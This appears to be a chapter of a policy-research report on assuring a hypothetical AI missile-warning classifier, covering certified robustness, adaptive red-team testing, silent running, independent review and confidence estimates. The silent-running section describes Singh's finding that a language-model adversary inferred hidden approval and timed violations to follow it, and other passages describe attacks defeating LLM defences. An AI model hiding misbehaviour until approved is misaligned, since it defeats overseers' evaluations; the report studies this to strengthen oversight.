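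Either way, it would have to use a different classifier, because smoothing alters the model's answers. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on undisturbed inputs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' model got 67 per cent of undisturbed images right with light noise and 44 per cent with heavy noise.

Progress since then has been steady but limited. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model gets right with a guarantee out to a stated radius. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, it was 49 per cent in 2019. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 60.6 per cent for its own method, which adjusts the noise to each image, and 64.4 per cent for an existing method with fixed noise. At radius 2.0, the best result in the paper's comparison is 25.2 per cent, against 19 per cent in 2019. Even at the smaller radius, more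 than a third of the images have no adequate guarantee. Each certificate covers the worst case for one image, but certified accuracy is an average over images, and C10 concerns every launch.

Some newer figures look much better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison. The paper measures change differently, as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and these figures are for a change of 3.0. The method treats the model as linear near each input, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need. Unless someone also bounds the error in that approximation, the results seem closer to estimates than guarantees.

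Other methods analyse the model's internal calculations and give a guarantee with no chance of error, but Sun and colleagues say these methods scale poorly to large models. Smoothing certificates can be wrong, usually with a probability of up to one in 1,000, because they rely on an estimate of $p$ from a finite sample. The sample size also limits the radius. With 10,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is about 0.80, even if every copy gets the same answer.

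Certification time also matters. On one high-end graphics processor, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture by the standard method and 23 seconds by their own. At 14 seconds each, a burst of 40 events would take more than nine minutes. The program could certify archived launches in advance, but those certificates would not cover the next real launch. With more processors, it could certify events as they arrive and send any event without an adequate certificate straight to an assessor. This is attractive, but it gives the adversary another way to fill the assessor's list.

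A guarantee of this kind covers only a defined change to the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if $p$ is all that anyone knows about the model, the guaranteed set is exactly the ball of radius $R$. Physical changes are not confined to that ball. A passing cloud that alters 1,000 pixels by 50 levels each changes the input by about 6.2, more than ten times the radius in the example. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) describes how researchers have extended smoothing to rotated and shifted images and to corrupted training data. There are also certificates against patches, which are patterns that someone places on an object to mislead a detector, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that these depend on a patch size and number fixed in advance. Each extension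 covers only its own defined change, so someone must first describe mathematically everything the adversary could do to the scene. The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, so if the classifier already underrates a missile, the certificate covers that wrong answer.

Within the defined set, a certificate is still the strongest evidence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with the results of fixed attacks on software that detects intruders in network traffic. In every comparison, the software withstood more attacks than the certificates required, by up to 30 percentage points. This is only a consistency check, and an adaptive test would probably have narrowed the margin. For the classifier, a certificate could replace the laboratory search behind C11 for small changes, but it would not strengthen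 C12, the step from the laboratory to real scenes.

### Adaptive tests and red teams

In adaptive tests, testers can search a wider range of changes than anyone can certify. A red team plays the adversary in this way, often against a whole system. The weakness of such tests is that one way past a defence is enough to show that it fails, whereas a defender has to show that there is none (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

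Published defences have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues retested nine that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and claimed to withstand an opponent with full access to the model. Seven owed their good results to an effect that hindered the standard tests without making the model much more robust. The researchers got past six of those seven completely and the other partly.

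At that time only about a third of new defences came with adaptive tests. By 2020 nearly all did, but this had not solved the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all thirteen using existing tools. The developers had often reused a test designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

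More recent retests have mostly gone the same way:

- Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective.
- One image defence claimed 70.6 per cent accuracy under attack, but two later evaluations put it at about 46 per cent, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).
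- Zheng and colleagues compared eleven patch defences under common conditions and found that adaptive tests could substantially bypass existing ones, though some types held up better than others.
- For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences it retested, with success rates above 50 per cent.
- The same review gives success rates above 90 per cent against twelve further defences, from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study that calls strong adaptive testers essential to a convincing evaluation.

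In the four studies that counted individual defences in this way (the 2018 and 2020 studies and the two on language models), 40 of 42 defences failed at least partly. Retesters choose what to retest, so the failure rate across all defences may be different. But Athalye and colleagues included every defence of the relevant kind from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs before they knew the results, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

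Some defences have held up. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one, based on image compression, that kept most of its accuracy under extensive adaptive tests. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading examples, has also lasted. However, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this protection does not transfer from one threat model to another, so an adversary who finds a kind of change that the developers left out of training may face little resistance.

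Part of the work may also be getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents 51 real defence implementations, and the best agent defeated 21 per cent of them. Those agents used models from early 2025 or before, and current models would presumably do better. The classifier's threat model already assumes that an attacker can rehearse without limit against a copy, and such agents would make that assumption less pessimistic than it may have looked.

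How much, then, is "no failure found" worth? Let $w$ be the probability, before the test, that a weakness exists, and $d$ the probability that the testers would find it if it does. If they find nothing, the probability that a weakness is there anyway is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d) + 1 - w}.$$

Given the record, $w = 0.9$ seems a fair starting point for the probability that the model has a weakness. If testers had an even chance of finding a weakness and found none, the probability falls only to 0.82. It falls to 0.47 if their chance of finding one, $d$, was 0.9, and to 0.08 if $d$ was 0.99. A clean report is therefore nearly worthless from weak testers and quite valuable from very good ones. Its value depends almost entirely on $d$, which test reports seldom give.

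The program can estimate $d$ by having a separate team plant weaknesses in copies of the classifier and counting how many the testers find. If the testers find all 30 planted weaknesses, the $3/n$ bound puts $d$ above about 90 per cent for weaknesses of that sort. Unplanned weaknesses are probably harder to find, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

Some signs of a weak test are easier to check. Athalye and colleagues point out that testers who may change the input without limit should always succeed, so if they don't, the test is faulty. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists poorly chosen test settings and too narrow a range of attacks among the usual reasons for overrating a defence. The range matters a great deal. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, cites a study of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models'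 worst-case results were below random guessing, even where their averages had improved.

An adaptive test can support sub-claim C11, which should state that named testers with full knowledge of the design, working for a stated time on a stated range of changes, found no drop larger than 0.10. Cryptographers come to trust a cipher by relying on a similar record of failed attempts to break it. The test cannot show that no larger drop exists. It also cannot support C19, that no single cause defeats both the classifier and the measures meant to reveal its errors, unless the testers worked on both at once.

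### Data and supply-chain records

Records of where the data and software came from support several claims that no test of the model can. Kapusta and colleagues list training data provenance and cybersecurity test reports among the evidence that an AI system's assurance should rest on.

For the invented classifier, the developers compute a digital fingerprint of every training file when it enters the archive. If the fingerprint still matches a year later, the file has not been changed since, as stated in C6. Similar checks on the software and repeated tests on the installed system support C13, that assessors see the scores of the version the testers examined. These results are strong because it is practically impossible for a forger to alter a file without changing its fingerprint.

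A fingerprint does not show whether the file was sound when it arrived. A recording of a launch that a foreign state staged to mislead the developers is authentic, complete and unaltered, and it will pass every check. File records therefore cannot support C7, the claim about what the classifier has learned from the adversary's own launches. Records of who launched each missile are more useful here, because the developers need them for the trial retraining that leaves out one country's launches.

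Certificates for corrupted training data typically guarantee a result as long as the adversary controls no more than a given number of examples. But if the archive holds 40 recordings of some missile, the state that built it probably supplied all 40, so a guarantee that tolerates three bad examples would not apply.

Components trained by others are a further problem. Sun and colleagues built their smoothed ImageNet models from two such components, a noise remover with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. A warning program that copied this design might never see the data used to train them. The smoothing guarantee would hold even if someone had tampered with the components, because it assumes nothing about the model, but the guaranteed answer could be one the tamperer chose. The program could train its own components on infrared data, but that would take time and probably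 reduce accuracy.

### Trials with real sensors

No evidence yet supports the step from laboratory data to real scenes, and only real sensors can supply it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that the value of a simulation depends on how faithful its model is, and the value of a physical trial depends on how many situations it covers and for how long.

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and photographed them with a phone at several distances, angles and light levels, taking 540 pictures in all. The defences scored 30 to 50 per cent lower at some angles than at others, and the patches had less effect from farther away. No single conversion factor would therefore turn a laboratory score into a field score, even for pedestrians photographed from a few metres away.

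A satellite program cannot take 540 pictures in an afternoon. Suppose it records ten of its own country's missile tests in a year, and the classifier puts all ten on the list. The $3/n$ shortcut is too inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact calculation allows a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. Comparing the same launches with the simulator's predictions, as C12 requires, provides more evidence. Ten predictions within 0.02 would be fair evidence for ordinary launches of known missiles. The developers should lodge the predictions with someone else before each launch, because they may otherwise be tempted to adjust the simulator afterwards and call the result a success.

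A government could in principle check the simulator on disguised launches by disguising some of its own test launches, but the tests would be expensive and visible to other countries' sensors, and they would cover only the disguises the government had thought of.

### Silent running beside the existing system

In silent running, the classifier scores live events but assessors do not see the scores, so a wrong score harms nobody. This provides the best evidence on whether the classifier can handle the real mixture of events, faults and weather.

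In twelve months the classifier would score about 78,000 events, of which about 60 would be launches. If it missed none of them, the result would support an upper bound of about 5 per cent on its rate of missed launches. That bound is weaker than the one from the archive, but these events are new and nobody selected them. The program could also count how often the monitor would have removed the scores on a normal day, which would help show whether the monitor's limits in C18 are workable.

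Counting the classifier's errors during silent running requires knowing what each event really was. If a radar also detected the missile, the event's label is reliable. Otherwise, the label comes from the assessors' own judgement of the infrared data, and an event that both they and the classifier wrongly dismissed would be recorded as an agreement. For events no radar detected, silent running can therefore show that the classifier matches the present system, but not where both are wrong.

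It also leaves out the assessors, so it cannot test whether they would overtrust the scores. C20 to C22, on how people use the scores, need separate trials.

The most serious limit is that the opponent can wait. Singh considers an adversary who behaves normally until the evaluators approve a system, and then acts. While the adversary is dormant, everything the evaluators see is exactly what they would see if there were no adversary, so no test can tell the two apart. Suppose that evaluators approve a sound system with probability at least $1-\gamma$ and then let it handle $H$ events without further inspection. If the failure rate is $v$ under attack and $p$ otherwise, the expected number of additional failures is at least

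$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma).$$

If an opponent's disguise defeats the classifier half the time, the normal miss rate is close to zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.05, ten disguised launches after approval produce about 4.75 additional misses. The formula does not include the length of the silent running. A longer or stricter test gives better evidence about the test period, but it does not change this figure as long as sound systems still pass.

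The argument requires that the opponent can tell when the model has been approved. This is realistic for a warning model, since the Space Force has publicly announced that it accepted new warning software. Singh also found that a language model acting as the opponent could infer a hidden approval from noisy hints and time its interventions to follow the approval.

Continued observation with the power to withdraw approval changes the result. In one of Singh's experiments, against an adversary that could see the monitoring rule, live monitoring cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although withdrawal also meant that the agents did less work. Withdrawing the classifier would do little harm, because assessors still see every event without its scores. But this kind of monitoring has to notice the first few failures before it can stop the rest, and a state preparing a first strike may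 need only one failure.

Silent running also takes time. The top claim lapses with any retraining, so a year of silent running for version 4.1 would not count for version 4.2. The program should replay the recorded year through the new version, which would take a few days, but the replay is an ordinary test on old events, and a foreign state may have introduced a new missile since then. A few months of silent running, followed by continued monitoring in service, might be better than a full year.

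### The evidence assigned to the claims

The table matches the invented evidence for the classifier to the numbered claims in the outline. None of the evidence supports C3, the claim about the list of routes, because every kind of evidence starts from routes that somebody has already thought of.

| Evidence | Claims | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on 120,000 archived events, 92 of them launches, with no errors | C9 | Fewer than about 3.3 per cent of launches like those in the archive go wrong | "Every" launch, new missiles, and inputs that an adversary chooses |
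| Certificates for archived launches, if the developers smooth the classifier | C10 | No change within the certified radius takes those launches off the list | Larger or physical changes, and launches outside the archive |
| Adaptive laboratory tests | C11 | Testers found no drop above 0.10 with a stated effort | Weaknesses they missed |
| Joint adaptive tests of the classifier and the monitor (not yet done) | C19 | Nothing so far | Whether one action or one gap in the archive defeats both |
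| File fingerprints and access logs | C6 | Nobody has changed the files since they entered the archive | Whether the recorded launches were staged |
| Launch records, and retraining without the adversary's launches | C7 | A rough size for the adversary's influence | What the adversary chose not to show |
| Repeated tests on the installed system | C13, C24 | The installed version matches the tested one, and the display blocks unapproved versions | Tampering that came before the tested copy |
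| Reports from the cybersecurity and personnel offices | C25 | The adversary cannot alter the links, software or display, or watch the assessors, if the reports are right | Undetected intruders and insiders |
| Recordings of the country's own missile tests | C12 | The simulator predicts scores for ordinary launches of known missiles | Foreign and disguised launches |
| Twelve months of silent running | C9, C18 | Performance on the real mixture of events, and how often the monitor would remove scores | An opponent who waits, and errors that the present system shares |
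| Timed trials, and assessor trials lasting several weeks | C4, C21 | Speed of first looks, and behaviour during the trials | Behaviour during an alert (C22), and the long-run rate of false reports |
| Design documents and test logs | C16, C17 | Assessors can open all the sensor data, and radar reports take a separate route | Whether a radar sees the missile in time |
| Intelligence estimate | C14 | The adversary can cause at most 12 launch-like events a minute, if the estimate is right | Capabilities that nobody has observed |
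| None | C3 | Nothing | Routes that nobody has listed |

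## Independent review and challenge

Every kind of evidence for the hypothetical classifier leaves gaps, and someone has to judge whether they matter. The program office is the wrong body to do this because its staff chose the tests, their schedule depends on the result, and after years of work on the classifier they probably believe in it. Even honest people whose job is to argue that a system is acceptable will mostly look for evidence that it is.

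### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had come into contact with a hot pipe, a danger created by design choices made decades earlier. Contractors and officials had finished the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, only the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

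The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many. These hazards included the one that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence team that had commissioned the work then rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

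QinetiQ was formally independent because it was a separate company, but nobody checked that it had reviewed anything. People also assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and they could easily assume the same of a warning model. After a year of silent running without trouble, staff might conclude that the model was reliable, although the record would look just as clean if an opponent were waiting to act.

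In a speech to Britain's nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases, two of which concern review. Auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance, and the cases argued that a platform was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. He noted that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar evidence from a former railway inspector, who said auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

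Critics of safety cases often cite this history. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review named safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's own conclusion was narrower. He called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, give operators a major role and stop contracting them out. The advice against contracting out concerns who writes the case, and someone independent of the writers still has to judge it.

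### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and argued against regulating by safety case in the United States. She summarised her reasons in a 2014 mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Her main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. She thinks it affects reviewers as well as writers, so asking an official to evaluate each argument on its merits doesn't solve the problem. She would rather have regulators prescribe requirements based on past experience. In a later message, she explained that engineers who must follow a specific process do not choose what to tell the regulator, and so cannot leave out negative evidence.

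Leveson's argument for a prescribed process is strong where regulators know which process works, as they may after decades of accidents with one type of machine. They have no comparable experience with learned warning models that a state is trying to deceive. An opponent who learned of a fixed list of tests could also prepare a deception that the list did not cover. Even a prescribed process leaves choices to people, such as which launches go into the test set. The argument does support a mandatory minimum, though, such as requiring programs to disclose failed tests.

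Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are not opponents of safety cases, since Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development.

### Searching for defeaters

A reviewer asked whether a case is convincing may well find that it is, so the usual response is to ask the reviewer to find the flaw instead. The reviewer is still biased, but now toward finding fault with the case.

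Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds challenge into the assurance case. Engineers list the reasons for doubting a claim and gain confidence by eliminating them, so more evidence helps only if it removes a doubt. If every launch in the classifier's test set came from the same two sites, another thousand recordings from those sites would not remove the doubt about how well it detects launches from other sites.

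Goal Structuring Notation now has an extension for drawing such challenges, which separates rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim directly. For example, a recorded launch that scored 0.74 would rebut the claim that every real launch scores at least 0.80 without interference (C9). An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, as the fact about the two sites does. The distinction helps reviewers because undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook when there is no wrong output to point to.

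Assurance 2.0 goes further by requiring an answer to every known defeater. Barrett and colleagues, who applied it in their hacking example, recommend appointing challengers whose goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Some should come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

The newest proposal, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), is a card for documenting each challenge, or defeater. Based on a review of 46 papers, it has fields for 16 criteria, such as who raised the defeater, which assumptions it rests on, how serious it is, how the developers answered it and what risk remains. In one example, the assurance case for a small drone assumed that combining several sensors made its detection of other aircraft more reliable. The card recorded that combining badly calibrated sensors amplified their shared errors. A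 warning program that fused infrared and radar data would need to check for the same weakness.

There is little evidence that this reply works. Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for two systems, the drone and a molecular circuit, and published twelve more as examples. They show that people can complete the cards and that doing so brings out unstated assumptions. They have not shown that reviewers who use the cards find more flaws than reviewers who don't, and they leave user studies to future work. A developer could also make a case look more thoroughly challenged than an honest one by recording and answering many minor defeaters while leaving out the serious ones. Gohar and colleagues warn of this practice, which they call "defeater hacking".

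A warning program could test the method at modest cost by planting flaws in copies of an old assurance case, giving one group of reviewers the cards and another group ordinary instructions, and counting the flaws each group found. Twenty planted flaws would reveal only a large difference between the groups, but even that would be better evidence than is available now. A structured search still seems the best answer to Leveson, because it records what the reviewers attacked, so a later reader can see what they missed.

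### Who reviews nuclear systems today

The closest American model is the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which a military department convenes to study a particular weapon system. Under the Department of Defense's safety manual, its members come from the military departments, Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Department of Energy. They must have extensive experience with nuclear weapon systems and no direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the system under study. They receive a data package at least 30 days before the study starts. Groups study a system several times during development and at least every five years once it is in service.

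The manual protects disagreement well. Members form their judgments independently, and the chair must ensure that the report includes all opinions. Every participating member signs the report, and nobody may change it afterward except to correct administrative errors. If the group finds hazardous conditions, the chair may recommend that operations stop, and the notice to the military department must include any minority opinions.

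The group can only make recommendations. It has no oversight responsibility, and the department that convened it may reject its findings if it gives reasons. The manual also suits weapons already in service better than new components. A group may conclude that a system meets the standards, that it does not, or that nobody can verify whether it does. In the last case the group drafts rules that let operations continue, which is reasonable for a missile already in its silo. The invented classifier, with four unsupported claims, would also count as unverified, but nobody depends on it yet, so it makes sense to wait. A warning model probably falls outside these groups' scope anyway.

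The remit of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation includes nuclear command and control, but the office is much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions.

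The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects in a June 2026 report. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the test office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. It was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route to fielding. Its staff told the auditors they were covering systems outside their background and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, the field closest to deceiving a sensor. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but they did not report a confirmed case.

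A program office therefore could not count on this office to review a warning model in depth, especially if it bought the model through a fast-track route. The reviewing office is still legally independent, but that does not give it the staff for such reviews.

Fail-safe reviews are closer in scope to this problem. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. "Related systems" could include warning, which the surety standards largely leave out. The article calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct reviews that take account of AI. It questions three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems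 behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that testing can adequately validate a technology.

The doubt about testing matters most for the classifier, but periodic reviews are infrequent. If reviewers returned every five years and the developers retrained the classifier twice a year, the reviewers would miss nine of every ten versions.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, usefully divides the evidence it expects for computer-based safety systems into two parts. Evidence of "production excellence" comes from the people who specify and build the system. For "independent confidence building", a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods, and independent assessors examine the test programme. Reviewers of a learned component likewise have to examine the trained model itself, because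 good development practice cannot show what the model has learned.

### A review procedure for the classifier

No existing body has the scope, staff and power needed to review the classifier, but a program could combine the best features of existing bodies into a review procedure.

Reviewers need independent funding, reporting lines and data. A contractor that hopes for more work from the program office has a reason to review the model favorably, so the funds should come from a separate budget that the office cannot cut. The reviewers should report to an official who gains nothing from early fielding. They also need data on launches that the developers have never seen. If they set aside every third launch that a radar confirmed, they would have at most about 20 a year. If the model missed none of the 20, that would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its miss rate is below about 14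 per cent. Twenty launches are too few to establish reliability, but they could expose a classifier that does much worse on fresh launches than on the developers' own test set.

Reviewers also need full access to the classifier's weights (its learned parameters), its training data and the records of who launched what. The threat model assumes that the adversary has a copy of the classifier, so reviewers who can see only its scores would be weaker than the adversary they stand in for. Most importantly, they need the results of failed tests. Suppose that the classifier misses 2 per cent of simulated launches and that each test uses 100 new ones. One test has a 13 per cent chance of showing no misses. If the developers run ten tests and submit only the best result, there is a 76 per cent chance that the reviewers see a perfect score.

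A separate team should then attack the system, because the developers' adaptive tests reflect their ideas about what might go wrong, and published defences have often failed when outsiders retested them. This team should also run the joint tests of the classifier and the monitor that C19 still lacks.

The reviewers should put each defeater in writing, and the developers should answer in writing. It is worth challenging claims that already count as supported, since nobody else is likely to look at them again. Here is an invented card, shortened from the published format:

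| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C4: the four assessors on duty can give 12 events a first look within a minute |
| Defeater | Unless the timed trials took place early in day shifts, with assessors who knew that a burst was coming |
| Source | A former assessor compared the trial records with the duty roster |
| Why it matters | If a tired or surprised assessor needs 30 seconds for a first look instead of 20, four assessors can handle 8 events a minute, not 12 |
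| Assumption | Fatigue and surprise slow a first look by about half |
| Developers' answer | Repeat the trials, unannounced, on every shift |
| Limits of the answer | Assessors may recognise a simulated burst |
| Remaining risk | Slower work in a real crisis |
| Status | Open; C4 changes from supported to conditional |

Someone who had worked as an assessor raised this defeater. A machine learning specialist would probably have accepted the timed trials and gone back to examining the model, which is a good reason to put operators on the review team. Nobody consulted the Nimrod's operators, who might have raised similar points.

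Reviewers who disagree with the majority should be able to record their reasons, as the surety groups' members can. The final decision-maker should receive the dissent in full, not a summary such as "the team discussed several minor concerns." Dissent is most valuable when it comes from the only person on the team who knows a subject, since a vote would hide it.

Finally, the reviewers need the power to refuse. If they only advise, a program under pressure can proceed despite their objections. Under the procedure proposed here, a refusal would block the classifier unless a named senior official overrode it in writing and accepted the risk. A reasonable objection is that reviewers may refuse too often, because they get blamed for an approval that goes wrong but not for a useful tool that never enters service. The classifier's benefit is modest and assessors can work without it, so an unnecessary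 refusal would do little harm here, though it could do more for a model that replaced a failing system. To limit the problem, reviewers who refuse should name the claim that failed and the evidence that would change their decision. Similarly, a surety group that recommends a halt must also recommend the conditions for resuming.

Reviewers who join early can still change the design, but after two years of advising they may feel that the classifier is partly theirs. It would be better to use one team for early criticism and another for the final decision, with at most one or two members in common.

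### Secrecy

The details of a warning model are secret for good reason, but secrecy makes independent review harder because fewer people can take part. If each reviewer had a 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others, ten reviewers would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it between them, while three would have a 49 per cent chance. The real difference is probably larger, because the few people with clearance tend to share training and employers and so miss the same things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Few people know both fields, and even fewer of them have a clearance.

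Secrecy also limits what some of the remaining reviewers can see. In a surety group's study, the chair may see information about specific security vulnerabilities, but other members see it only if they need to know, and the group leaves specific findings from those discussions out of its open findings. A review of a warning model is mainly about its vulnerabilities, so a member who could not see them could not judge the top claim. Everyone who signs the report should therefore have the same access.

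The trend is toward less disclosure. The Pentagon's test office has put its reports behind a login that requires a department access card. Some of this material had been public for years, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. An official justified the change by saying that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Two members of Congress objected that publication helps ensure that the military fixes critical deficiencies.

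The official's concern has merit, and it applies strongly to an assurance case, because a list of open defeaters (unresolved weaknesses) would show an opponent where to begin. But the threat model assumes an opponent who knows the design, and the case should already survive one, so the program would give up little by letting more cleared outsiders see the design. The list of open defeaters needs the tightest protection.

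A program could also build a second classifier of the same design, train it on unclassified infrared recordings, and let university researchers attack it openly. Weaknesses in the design would probably appear in both versions, but the public version would not reveal weaknesses that come from the secret data. An opponent could read any published findings, so the program would have to ask the researchers to delay publication until it had fixed the real classifier.

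### Machine-assisted review

Reviewing an assurance case is slow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites a safety case for an air traffic control system that exceeds 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up checking how it looks instead of whether it holds. A standard review method has four stages: understanding the argument, checking that it follows the notation, checking that it is stated fully enough, and trying to defeat it. A reviewer short of time is likely not to reach the last stage.

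Software could take over some of the earlier work. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and asked four language models to apply them to assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes invented others, and some of their comments were too general to help. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones would probably do better, though the study offers no direct evidence of that.

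Using a language model to check a warning model's assurance case for consistency seems sensible. It could compare every number in the case with the test report it comes from, or list claims that depend on the same data file, and a person can confirm each finding in a minute. Relying on a language model's opinion that no defeater remains is much riskier because, like a weak tester, it may report no problems after missing some. Planting flaws in the case would show how well the software finds them.

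Using language models in the review also creates new risks. If the developers wrote the case with the same model the reviewers used to check it, the reviewers could miss the same flaws the developers missed. The software would need to run on a classified network, and the threat model would have to cover it, since an adversary who tampered with it might hide a weakness from the reviewers without touching the classifier.

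### Putting numbers on doubt

Some doubt about most claims will remain after the review, and a decision-maker will want to know how much there is in total. Barrett and colleagues use two methods from Assurance 2.0 to estimate this. Both start with an estimate of the probability $d_i$ that each sub-claim is false and assume that the top claim requires every sub-claim to be true.

The "sum of doubts" method adds the estimates:

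$$D \le d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n.$$

If there are five sub-claims and the doubt about each is 5 per cent, the doubt about the top claim is at most 25 per cent. This limit holds however the sub-claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The "product" method assumes that the sub-claims are independent, which gives

$$D = 1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots(1-d_n).$$

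For the same five sub-claims, $D = 1 - 0.95^5$, so there is about a 23 per cent chance that at least one is false, even though each seems nearly certain on its own.

If a single hidden cause would make all five sub-claims false together, and nothing else could make any of them false, the total doubt is only 5 per cent. When the case needs every claim, failures that coincide do less damage than failures that are spread out. The opposite is true when either of two layers of defence would be enough, because a shared cause can defeat both. Anyone calculating the total doubt therefore has to know which parts of the case are alternatives and which are all necessary.

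The confidence needed in each component rises quickly with the size of the case. Barrett and colleagues found that, in a seven-component fragment of their hacking case, 95 per cent confidence in the whole needed about 99.3 per cent in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims that depend on judgments about uncertain future events. The outline for the invented classifier has 17 claims without sub-claims, and would need about 99.7 per cent in each for the same overall confidence.

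Suppose reviewers put the doubt at 30 per cent for each of the case's four unsupported claims and 1 per cent for each of the other 13. If the claims are independent, the total doubt is 79 per cent. Removing all doubt about the 13 would lower the total to 76 per cent, but halving the doubt about just one of the four would lower it to 74 per cent. If the reviewers had chosen 20 per cent instead of 30, the total would start at 64 per cent. The total therefore depends heavily on a guess, though the advice about where to work next hardly changes.

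Supporters of numerical estimates say these help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce, but they think trying to produce them improves the case. They also suggest asking several language models for estimates in rounds. This would make the process easier to repeat, but the estimates could still be wrong in the same way each time.

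Sceptics want evidence that calculated confidence figures are meaningful. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible result, and seldom a controlled experiment or a historical study. Gohar and colleagues add that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

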